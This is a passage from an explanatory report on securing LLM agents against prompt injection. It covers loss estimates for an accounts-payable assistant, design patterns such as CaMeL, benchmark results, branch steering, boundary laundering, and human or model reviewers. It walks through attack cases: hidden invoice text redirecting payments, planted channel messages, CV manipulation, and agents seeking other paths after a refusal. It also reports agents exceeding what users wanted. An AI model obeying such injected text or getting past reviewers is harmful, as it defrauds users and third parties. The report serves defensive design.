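A reviewer who plans only for impact can rule out almost any useful task, including many that companies entrust to employees, by imagining a bad enough outcome. This approach also still depends on some judgements about likelihood, since a company that relies on the bank's daily cap assumes that the bank's software will enforce it. HSE deals with this by using credible scenarios, which move from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible as uncertainty increases.

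The impact-only rule is more convincing for the fixed limit. If a single successful attack would do unbearable harm, the company would need an attack success rate too low to demonstrate, and even that rate might not last. It should instead assume that an attack will succeed and ask whether it could survive the result. For smaller losses, ignoring measured rates would waste useful information. A company can use them to compare models and safeguards, provided it uses the rate for the weakest path, takes the upper end of the estimate and repeats the tests after any change. The business would then survive the financial losses of a bad month.

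### Who bears the loss

Expected loss depends on which losses the company includes, and companies tend to include only their own. If a supplier tricks the assistant into disclosing the whole ledger, the company may lose very little, but the other suppliers' prices would no longer be secret. Those suppliers received none of the £120,000 saving, and nobody asked them to accept the risk.

NIST says that residual risk directly affects end users and other people, and recommends documenting it so that users know the risks. OpenAI says that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. Documentation does little for a job applicant who has no say in which software reads the CVs, and holding the deployer responsible afterwards does not restore an interview the applicant has already lost.

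This is a reason to set a separate, stricter limit for harm to outsiders, as HSE does by making its limit for the public ten times lower than its limit for workers. Suppose that a small supplier would fail if its money arrived several weeks late, and that the company adopts HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for this harm. At a success rate of 0.2%, the company expects one successful attack every ten years. If each successful attack diverted the payments of one randomly chosen supplier, each of the 400 suppliers would have about a 1-in-4,000 chance of losing its payments in a given year. That is two and a half times the limit, and the chance would be higher for suppliers that attackers prefer.

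### Why irreversible harm counts for more

A company can make up for an ordinary loss with later profits, but a bankrupt company has no later profits. An average over many years therefore means little if the company goes bankrupt early. With a 9.5% chance of bankruptcy each year, it would have only a 37% chance of surviving ten years, compared with 99% if the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000.

Smaller harms can be irreversible too. OpenAI notes that reading sensitive data may not change any system, but the disclosure can't always be undone. A company can restore a supplier's bank details in minutes, but a competitor who has seen its prices will remember them. HSE demands more stringent measures as uncertainty grows, especially if the consequences would be irreversible or affect future generations.

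The ordinary comparison also changes if losses can be reversed. If the bank could recover half the stolen money, the loss per successful attack would fall to £200,000 and the break-even success rate would double to 1.2%. The company should assume such a recovery only if it has evidence of how much banks recover.

A decision to withhold a task can usually be reversed. A company that does not let its assistant handle payments this year gives up some savings, but it can reconsider next year with better evidence. This favours waiting when the risk estimates are poor and the possible harm is permanent.

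### The cost of refusing

If the company decides not to use the assistant, it still has to pay about 12,000 invoices a year some other way. OpenAI compares three ways to pay invoices. An employee checks each invoice against the order and the supplier's record, and can ask a colleague about anything odd. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, and adapts when information is missing.

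A language model, an employee and a system of fixed rules can all pay a fraudster. A convincing email may deceive the employee, and the system of fixed rules will pay a false invoice that satisfies them. NIST therefore calls for a human baseline when an AI system takes over people's work, although it concedes that comparisons are difficult because people and AI systems perform tasks differently. HSE also examines whether reducing one risk increases another, as when a ban on one solvent leads factories to use a more hazardous one.

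The company can include losses from fraud against its clerks in the comparison. Suppose that fraudsters would take £60,000 a year on average if clerks handled all the invoices, and that the £120,000 benefit does not already include this loss. Replacing the clerks would then avoid the loss as well as save their time, so the break-even success rate rises from 0.6% to £180,000 / (50 × £400,000), or 0.9%. This makes the assistant look somewhat better, but the break-even rate still lies between the two estimates.

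A clerk and an assistant that are fooled equally often can have very different expected losses, so the comparison should include how much each can lose as well as how often it fails. A clerk who accepts a false invoice usually makes one bad payment and may become suspicious of the next invoice. A hijacked assistant can change many suppliers' bank details within minutes, and the text that hijacked it may work again the next day.

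The fixed limit also applies to the alternatives to the model. If one large payment could ruin the company, giving the job back to a clerk who can release that payment on their own does not solve the problem, because fraudsters deceive clerks too. The company would have to limit how much any one person or program can pay out without an independent check.

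## Redesigning a task so that untrusted text cannot choose the actions

A cap on payments limits how much a hijacked model can pay out, but the attacker can still use the model's tools within that cap. A company can prevent this by redesigning the task so that outsiders' text never determines which action the system takes.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle behind such designs. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. The agent's output must also not cause harm later, for example through a link that leaks data when someone clicks it. An attacker may still fool the model, but can no longer control the tools by doing so.

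"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they run on today's kind of language model. It therefore focuses on useful agents that developers can secure now, though each will do fewer things.

### Six design patterns

Each of the six patterns gives up some flexibility in return for security:

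- Action-selector: the model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the result. A customer service chatbot might only be able to link to the customer's last order or to the password settings. It cannot handle requests that the developers did not foresee.
- Plan-then-execute: the model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss, and a malicious calendar entry cannot add a third call. The agent gives up the ability to change course, and the entry can still alter the text of the email.
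- Map-reduce: a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. Code or another model then combines the answers, so a malicious file can only affect its own answer. This does not suit tasks in which the model has to read several documents together.
- Dual LLM: a privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The privileged model can pass the quarantined model's answer to a tool without seeing it. It therefore cannot react to anything surprising in the answer.
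- Code-then-execute: the privileged model writes a complete program for the task, which can call tools and quarantined models. This allows more complicated plans, but the model has to anticipate everything the task might require.
- Context-minimisation: the system deletes the user's request from the model's input before the model writes its reply. A car dealer's chatbot could turn a request for a quote into a database query and then discard the request, so that a hidden demand for a huge discount cannot influence the quote. The reply also ignores anything useful that the query left out.

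Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023, and map-reduce is a special case of it. Unlike the other five patterns, context-minimisation mainly addresses direct injection by the user.

A design pattern does not make a task safe if the actions it permits are dangerous. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. They recommend combining patterns because no single one is likely to be enough for every threat.

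### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, puts the code-then-execute pattern into practice. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it handles a request:

1. A planner, which is a model that sees the user's request but no outside data, writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program sets out which tools to call and what to do with the results.
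2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program has to make sense of untrusted text, the interpreter gives that text to a quarantined model with no tools. The quarantined model returns a value in a required form, such as an email address, and the interpreter stores it without showing it to the planner.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value calculated from several others inherits their labels.
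5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, the values going into it and their labels, and then allows or denies the call.

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up Bob's email address in a team's chat channel and tell him about a meeting. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example program in which the planner writes three steps: read the channel, have the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

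An attacker has posted a message in the channel instructing any AI that reads it to forward the whole conversation to the attacker. An ordinary agent could follow that instruction. In CaMeL, the quarantined model reads the message but can only return an email address, so the program still has three steps, and the last one still sends only the meeting time.

The attacker could instead post a message giving their own address as Bob's new one. The quarantined model may return that address, and the planner will not catch the substitution because it never sees the address. But the interpreter has labelled the address as coming from the channel, so it blocks the call if a policy forbids sending messages to recipients taken from an untrusted source.

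The interpreter would block the call even if the address really were Bob's, because it would have come through the same channel. To allow the task, the developer has to get the address from a trusted source, such as a staff directory, or ask the user to confirm it. Much of the work of using CaMeL is finding trusted sources for the values that matter.

CaMeLoT adds a check before the program runs. It traces the possible paths through the program and tests them against rules about the whole sequence of steps. For example, a security team could require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program has no approval step, CaMeLoT rejects it before any tool runs and sends the planner a description of what to repair. CaMeL on its own might detect the problem only at the last step, after the earlier ones had taken effect. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to check them, so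 it may also reject some safe programs.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks in simulated applications, such as a bank account, and plants attackers' instructions in the data they read. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with two models, both with and without CaMeL's policy checks. They ran each task three times without an attack and three times under each of nine attacks.

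| Policy checks | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The attack totals differ because some runs did not finish. Separating the planner from outside text alone defeated almost every attack. The policy checks stopped the few that remained, but they reduced task completion from 69% to 37.5%. According to Garby and colleagues, the checks are so strict that they make many of the tasks impossible. The size of this drop is uncertain because there were only 16 tasks.

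Garby and colleagues built a competing agent, Randori, so they have an interest in finding weaknesses in CaMeL. Randori always enforces its checks, but its planner can declare in advance that a particular outside value is acceptable. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Carefully chosen exceptions may recover much of the usefulness that strict checks remove, although each exception gives an attacker an opening.

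In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the user's task would never involve, such as sending money when the user had only asked for a summary of transactions. A fixed plan generally defeats these attacks without any policy checks. In the other 47, the plan could already contain the action the attacker wanted. For example, an agent that pays invoices always has a payment in its plan. The company should therefore judge a defence by how it handles these 47 cases.

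These tests did not include an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents with and without CaMeL, using an extended version of AgentDojo and no policy checks. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it.

CaMeL also takes longer to run. *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes another defence, found it significantly slower than filters and protective prompts, partly because CaMeL's programs are longer than ordinary tool requests.

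### What a fixed plan guarantees

Peters-Gill and colleagues define the guarantee in terms of control flow, meaning the choice and order of tool calls. An agent has control-flow integrity if it can only follow a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. The plan may contain branches, such as "if the invoice is overdue, send a reminder". Untrusted text can affect which branch the agent takes but cannot add branches.

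This guarantee holds even if the quarantined model obeys every malicious instruction it reads. But it requires everything the planner reads to be trustworthy, including the user's request and the tool descriptions. A user who pastes text from a web page into their request, or a company that installs a connector with a poisoned description, may give the planner an attacker's instructions.

The protection against misuse of data also depends on the interpreter labelling values correctly. Garby and colleagues found several faults in CaMeL's labelling. In one, inserting an untrusted value into text made the value count as trusted. In another, a program could reveal whether a bank balance was above a certain level by leaving a variable unchanged, because CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. An attacker does not write the program, so they could exploit this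 only if the program happened to contain such a pattern. Garby and colleagues avoided this kind of fault in their own interpreter by proving mathematically that its labels follow the data.

#### Agents that give instructions to other agents

A security guarantee for each agent does not guarantee that the whole system is secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, all protected by CaMeL. A user asked the first agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. The first agent got the information from a second agent, which could read the database, and passed a summary to a third, which could send chat messages and emails.

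The database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The first two agents treated the instruction as untrusted data and followed their original plans. But the first agent then put the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent added a step to its plan and emailed the data to the attacker.

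Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They address it by sending instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels, so that the receiving planner gets only the instructions. This reduced the attack success rate from 0.2% to 0.0%. It also reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, though only modestly for the most capable models.

### Values, summaries and rankings that an attacker can still falsify

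Untrusted text can still introduce false information into a fixed plan. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, distinguish control-flow integrity from data-flow security, which would prevent outside text from manipulating the values that go into a tool call or decide between branches. The dual LLM pattern provides control-flow integrity but not data-flow security. In the calendar example, the attacker cannot make the agent email anyone except the boss, but can make it send the boss a false schedule.

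Policy checks help when a value has a trusted alternative, as Bob's address does. They cannot verify that a summary is accurate. If a task is meant to find out what a document contains, its result has to depend on what the author wrote.

An attacker may also obtain private data without adding an action. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a plan in which the quarantined model helps write a reply. An injection makes the model quote private notes in the reply, which the plan then sends as intended. A monitor can stop this if the notes are labeled. Even then, a small leak is possible if the plan sends a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer, because the number reveals the answer but carries no label.

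A redesign can limit manipulation even when the output is a judgement, such as a ranking of CVs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest giving each CV to a separate model, which records facts such as years of experience in fixed fields or scores the CV against set criteria. Ordinary code then ranks the candidates. An instruction hidden in one CV to reject everyone who worked for a certain company would fail, because the model that reads it has no access to the other CVs.

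An applicant can still use hidden text to make the model record ten years of experience instead of two. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a particularly good-looking CV would also improve the applicant's ranking, but hidden text lets the applicant deceive the model while showing an honest CV to anyone who later checks it. The employer could show recruiters the passage that each recorded fact came from, so they can compare the two.

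If the employer interviews a fixed number of people, an applicant who raises their own score pushes someone else off the list. The redesign would still violate a rule that no applicant may lose an interview because of a ranking another applicant could alter. The employer could meet that rule by interviewing everyone who passes a fixed standard, but it would then spend time interviewing applicants who passed only because of a false score.

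### Tasks whose next step depends on what the model reads

Some users want an agent to follow instructions in a document. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. In both attacks that succeeded against Randori, the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a malicious payment request. The agent did what the user asked, and only a judgement about the payment request itself could have revealed the fraud. Garby and colleagues note that the same few kinds of case remained unsolved in evaluations of other systems, including CaMeL's own evaluation, and they regard these cases as a limit of the whole approach.

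Forcing an open-ended task into a fixed plan can remove the protection altogether. Another AgentDojo task tells the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. With policy checks off, CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could run any of the available tools if instructed to. An attacker could then use injected text to select any of those tools, even though the agent never departed from its plan.

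Agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard have a similar difficulty, because they normally look at the screen before every step. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL so that the planner wrote branches for everything it expected might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. On a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the redesigned agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

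A plan with many branches also gives an attacker more to choose from. In an attack called branch steering, the attacker falsifies what the agent sees so that it takes a harmful branch already in the plan. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan told the agent to look for such notices and click them, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website.

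*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and Shumailov, 2026) tested this attack on 101 tasks. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against standard agents and 89.5% against agents with a basic dual LLM design, so preventing an attacker from adding actions gave almost no protection. The paper proposes fixing in advance which destinations and values each branch may use. In the cookie example, that could mean forbidding the branch that closes a notice from opening another website.

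### How this differs from filters and training

Filters and training only make attacks succeed less often. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) cites experiments by Pai in which attacks that simply used the vocabulary of the surrounding document, instead of an obvious command, evaded standard detectors more than 90% of the time.

A fixed plan without a payment tool prevents payments however the attacker words the request. An engineer can confirm this by reading the code, whereas tests alone could not provide the same assurance. CaMeL, run with policy checks and MiMo-v2.5, resisted all 141 attacks in the harder AgentDojo group, but Garby and colleagues calculate that its true resistance rate could be as low as 92.4%.

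Many products combine both kinds of defence, so a buyer has to find out which kind protects each action. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a Google browser agent whose design draws partly on CaMeL. A separate model called the User Alignment Critic checks each action the agent proposes and rejects any that does not serve the user's goal. It sees only a description of the action, so a web page cannot give it instructions directly. Google Cloud lists this critic among the protections in Chrome auto browse.

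Chrome's agent does not have CaMeL's guarantee, because the model that plans its actions still reads web pages. An attacker can influence what the model proposes, and the critic may approve a harmful action that appears to fit the user's goal. Some of Chrome's other protections are fixed rules. For example, the browser restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because a made-up address could contain private data. A company can rely on such a rule without estimating how often a model will be fooled, but it should treat the critic as a safeguard that sometimes fails.

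### Redesigning the accounts-payable assistant

Paying a supplier's invoice takes the same steps every time, so the company does not need a model to plan them. It replaces the invented accounts-payable assistant with a quarantined model and ordinary code. The model reads one invoice at a time and fills in three fields: supplier, amount and order number. It has no tools or memory and cannot read the ledger. The code then does the following:

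1. It checks that the supplier is one of the 400 on file, the amount is a number and the order number has the right format.
2. It finds the purchase order, which records what the company agreed to buy, and checks that the supplier and amount match and that the company has not already paid.
3. It pays the amount in the purchase order to the bank account in the ledger.
4. If any check fails, it sends the invoice to a clerk.

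The payment's amount and destination come from the company's own records. The invoice only determines which unpaid order the company pays, so most of the attacks on the original assistant no longer work.

| Attack on the original assistant | Why it fails after the redesign |
|---|---|
| Hidden text in an invoice changes a supplier's bank details | Neither the model nor the code can change bank details |
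| A supplier's email asks for a competitor's prices | The model cannot read the ledger or send a reply |
| A false note in memory affects later payments | The model keeps no notes and reads each invoice in a new session |
| A description of goods in the ledger contains instructions | No model reads the ledger |
| An error message contains an attacker's text | Only code and staff handle errors |

These attacks would fail even if the model obeyed every hidden instruction. The company could therefore choose a cheaper model that attackers fool more easily, provided it extracts the three fields accurately from genuine invoices.

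A false invoice that matches an order would still be paid. Suppose the company orders £2,000 of office furniture, and the supplier never delivers it but sends an invoice with the correct order number and amount. The model extracts the fields correctly, the code finds a match, and the company pays. This fraud doesn't involve prompt injection, and the code could catch it by also requiring a delivery record from warehouse staff.

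Prompt injection can also produce a false match. An invoice might show £1,500 to a human reader but contain hidden text that makes the model record £2,000. The supplier would gain no more than if it had openly billed £2,000. A stranger posing as the supplier would gain nothing directly, because the money would go to the real supplier's account.

The redesign greatly reduces the loss from a successful attack. The company had assumed an average loss of £400,000, but a false match now costs it one order, or about £2,000 if orders are the same size as the average invoice. Staff have to take over replies, changes to bank details and invoices that do not match. If that work costs £30,000 a year, another invented figure, the yearly saving falls from £120,000 to £90,000. With 50 hostile attempts a year, the break-even success rate is

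£90,000 / (50 × £2,000) = 90%

compared with 0.6% for the original assistant. Attackers would probably choose larger orders, but even at £20,000 each the break-even rate would be 9%. The comparison no longer depends on whether the model's true attack success rate is 0.2% or 2%. The company can also find the most that one invoice could cost it by looking at its largest unpaid order.

This assumes that the purchase orders and the ledger are correct. If the purchasing agent writes the orders, a hidden instruction in a supplier's catalogue could make it order goods the company does not need. The supplier's invoice would then match a real order, and the code would pay it. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same weakness, in which text that one agent should distrust becomes a trusted record for the next part of the system. The company has to redesign the purchasing agent as well, or have staff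 issue the orders.

The bank details in the ledger need the same care. An attacker who wants to change them now has to persuade a clerk.

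## When human approval makes a task acceptable

The redesigned payment system leaves its riskiest decision, changing a supplier's bank details, to a clerk. A company can similarly let an agent propose actions in other tasks and require a person to approve each one before it takes effect. Meta's Rule of Two allows an agent to have all three risky properties if it is supervised in this way.

When an irreversible action needs human approval, a hijacked agent can complete it only if a reviewer independently agrees. The protection therefore depends on the reviewer's miss rate, which is the share of harmful requests they approve.

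### What approval cannot prevent

Approval covers only the action that follows it. In OpenAI's example of the customer-case agent, rejecting a draft reply doesn't undo the agent's access to sensitive records or prevent it from sending that data out by other routes. The company using the agent has to block each of those routes or require approval for it too.

A reviewer's refusal may not end the attack. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after someone denies a request. A hijacked agent may therefore keep submitting different requests until the reviewer accepts one. The company can limit this by suspending a session after a few refusals.

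The action that runs can also differ from the one the reviewer approved. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) recommend tying each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient, and repeating the check if any of these changes after the review.

### What the reviewer needs to see

OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. For a change to a supplier's bank details, reviewers would see the supplier's name, the old and new account numbers, and the payments that will go to the new account. The payment system should supply these facts, because a hijacked model could write a falsely reassuring summary.

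Many approval prompts show little about what the user is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. In one case, an agent asked to run a script called setup.py. The request looked routine, but approving it allowed any code in the script to run.

Even an accurate description of an action may not give a reviewer enough information to decide whether to approve it. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note make the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. The reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what the file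 contains and what the user originally asked for.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the display matters by giving 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
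| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Organising those facts around the consequence may also have helped, but the 95% interval for the estimated difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. Even with the best display, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Their conditions were also favourable, because half the requests they saw were harmful, whereas a clerk might go months without seeing one.

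A more elaborate display can also make people overconfident. In user studies from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned record of an agent's steps made users more confident, especially when they were wrong.

### Checking against a source the attacker did not write

If a clerk checks a change of bank details by calling the phone number in the email that requested it, the clerk may be calling the attacker. The clerk should instead use a number that the company recorded before the request arrived, in a record that the assistant cannot edit. Similarly, a recruiter who approves a model's shortlist without reading the CVs adds no independent judgement.

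People often check work without finding the evidence that matters. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

Expertise may not help much if the reviewer is concentrating on the work. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete realistic tasks with compromised agents. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of candidates. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual.

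Only 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure" when they had seen a single warning at the start. The share was 20% with a reminder beside every reply and 25% with an alert that interrupted their work when the agent produced suspicious output. People with advanced technical expertise did slightly worse than others in all three groups. The paper gives inconsistent group sizes, so the comparison between warnings is less reliable than the overall finding. It also measured what people noticed without a formal approval step, which might have made them look more carefully.

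### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, has traditionally asked users before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, later put the figure at 97%.

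Most of the requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate alone does not prove that people are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to a plan than to a stream of individual commands.

To test attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request on screen with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

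These testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer or clerk at work. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was announcing an automated replacement for manual approval. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline within a session, because the stakes were equally low at the beginning and the end.

People who tire of approving requests may also switch the requests off. "Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files" found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of its 290 reports. Some users allowed every action because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt.

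Asking people to approve fewer actions does not guarantee better decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, for example by reading private messages. People who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time. Another group decided on only ten actions, including all seven excessive ones, because a model had automatically allowed the other eight. This group approved the excessive actions 46.1% of the time.

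Some of those approvals were matters of personal preference. For example, most people were happy for the agent to call the airport and confirm a flight. The figures therefore don't measure how often people would approve a fraud, but they do show that referring the right request to a person isn't enough, because that person may still make the wrong decision.

Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent, often because they stopped it as soon as it did something unexpected. A clerk can also stop an agent this way if the company accepts some delayed payments and does not penalise staff for refusing.

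### Choosing which actions need approval

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, proposes sorting actions by risk. Low-risk actions would run automatically, risky ones would need approval, and some would never be allowed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add a middle tier for moderate-stakes actions, which several agents must agree on. High-stakes actions would also need a person's approval. The agencies say the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent making this choice could be manipulated into skipping approval.

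A payment threshold is simpler to enforce. If the original accounts-payable assistant needed approval only for payments above £10,000, a clerk would see few of the invoices, which average £2,000. But an attacker who knew or guessed the threshold could request payments of £9,900. The assistant could make 25 of these in a day before reaching the bank's £250,000 cap. The threshold should therefore also apply to the total paid to each account and the combined total paid to all new accounts.

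The type of action can be a better criterion for requiring approval than the amount. Changing a supplier's bank details can redirect every later payment to that supplier, but a payment threshold would not catch the change because it moves no money. Suppose 40 of the 400 suppliers change their details each year, another invented figure. Calling each of them for ten minutes would take a clerk less than seven hours a year, while spending ten minutes on each of the 12,000 invoices would take 2,000 hours.

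### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's requests for approval with a second model that reviews the agent's actions. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Its performance did not decline over long sessions, and it requires far less human attention than manual review.

A second model may still share the first one's weakness. If it reads the same malicious email, it is exposed to the same instructions. Attacks that work on one model also tend to work on others, as the Gray Swan competition showed. Agreement among several agents is therefore weak evidence of safety if they all read the same text.

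Anthropic reduces this problem by restricting what auto mode's reviewer sees. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not tool results, where an injection would normally arrive. It also does not see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous.

Under this restriction, the reviewer cannot always tell where a value in a proposed action came from. A reviewer of the accounts-payable assistant, for example, might see a request to pay a supplier at a certain account, with no indication of whether the account number came from the ledger or from an attacker's email. An injection could therefore succeed by making the agent propose something that looks like its normal work.

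In Anthropic's tests of auto mode, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. Anthropic says that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

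Tests with prompt injection have had mixed results. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, made ten attempts in each of 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without the reviewer, so this is little evidence of how well the reviewer works. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Sol had full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review, so about three in ten of the otherwise successful attacks still got through. OpenAI has since updated that feature.

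Ordinary software can also act as the reviewer. Hossain and colleagues built a software monitor that records which data went into each file and blocks actions that break the user's original restrictions. With one agent, it reduced the harmful actions carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, compared with 104 without the monitor. The monitor was less effective against attacks designed to evade it, and it needs a complete record of what the agent has done.

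A company can also use a model and a person together, but multiplying their miss rates can underestimate how many dangerous commands get past both. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands. If the testers had been as likely to catch these as any others, they would have caught about 16, but they caught only six. The commands that the model missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

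A second model is still worth using when the realistic alternative is a tired person or no review at all. The company can also test it thousands of times, which it cannot do with a clerk. But OpenAI warns that such advisory checks should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. A fixed limit in the payment system should still apply regardless of the second model's output.

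### Adding approval to the risk estimate

Approval adds one factor to the formula for expected loss:

expected yearly loss = attempts × success rate × miss rate × loss per success

Suppose the company keeps the original accounts-payable assistant but has a clerk approve its payments and changes of bank details. With 50 hostile attempts a year and a 2% attack success rate, about one harmful request a year reaches the clerk. If the clerk approves it, the company still loses £400,000. The assistant's yearly benefit is still £120,000, before the cost of the clerk's time.

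| Clerk's miss rate | Expected frauds a year | Expected yearly loss | Benefit minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no useful review) | 1 | £400,000 | −£280,000 |
| 80% | 0.8 | £320,000 | −£200,000 |
| 20% | 0.2 | £80,000 | £40,000 |

The assistant breaks even at a miss rate of 30%. Thorough checking would lower the break-even rate because it uses up some of the saving. If the clerk spent ten minutes on each invoice at £25 an hour, the review would cost £50,000 a year and the break-even rate would fall to 17.5%.

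If a company has not measured its clerk's miss rate and assumes 20% because that sounds reasonable, its expected deficit of £280,000 becomes a gain of £40,000 without anyone being safer. Published miss rates vary too widely to use instead, because volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study missed 24.2% with the best display, while Anthropic's testers missed 86.4%. The company should leave approval out of the formula until it has measured the rate. This is the same as assuming a miss rate of 100%, the only assumption that cannot exaggerate the protection.

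Clerks may not be as careful as they say they are. In the study by Li and colleagues, 75.9% of participants said beforehand that they often checked a model's work, but few noticed the attacks. The company should therefore measure clerks' care by planting harmless test requests among the real ones and counting how many they approve. The tests should imitate attacks that have already fooled the assistant, because an email that fools a model may also fool a person. Some should come at the end of a long batch, when the clerk is tired.

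The company also needs enough tests to tell whether the clerk's miss rate is below the break-even rate of 30%. If the clerk misses ten of 50, the measured rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 34%. If the clerk misses 40 of 200, the interval narrows to about 15% to 26%, which is entirely below 30%. Regular tests may keep the clerk alert, so the measured rate may hold only while the tests continue.

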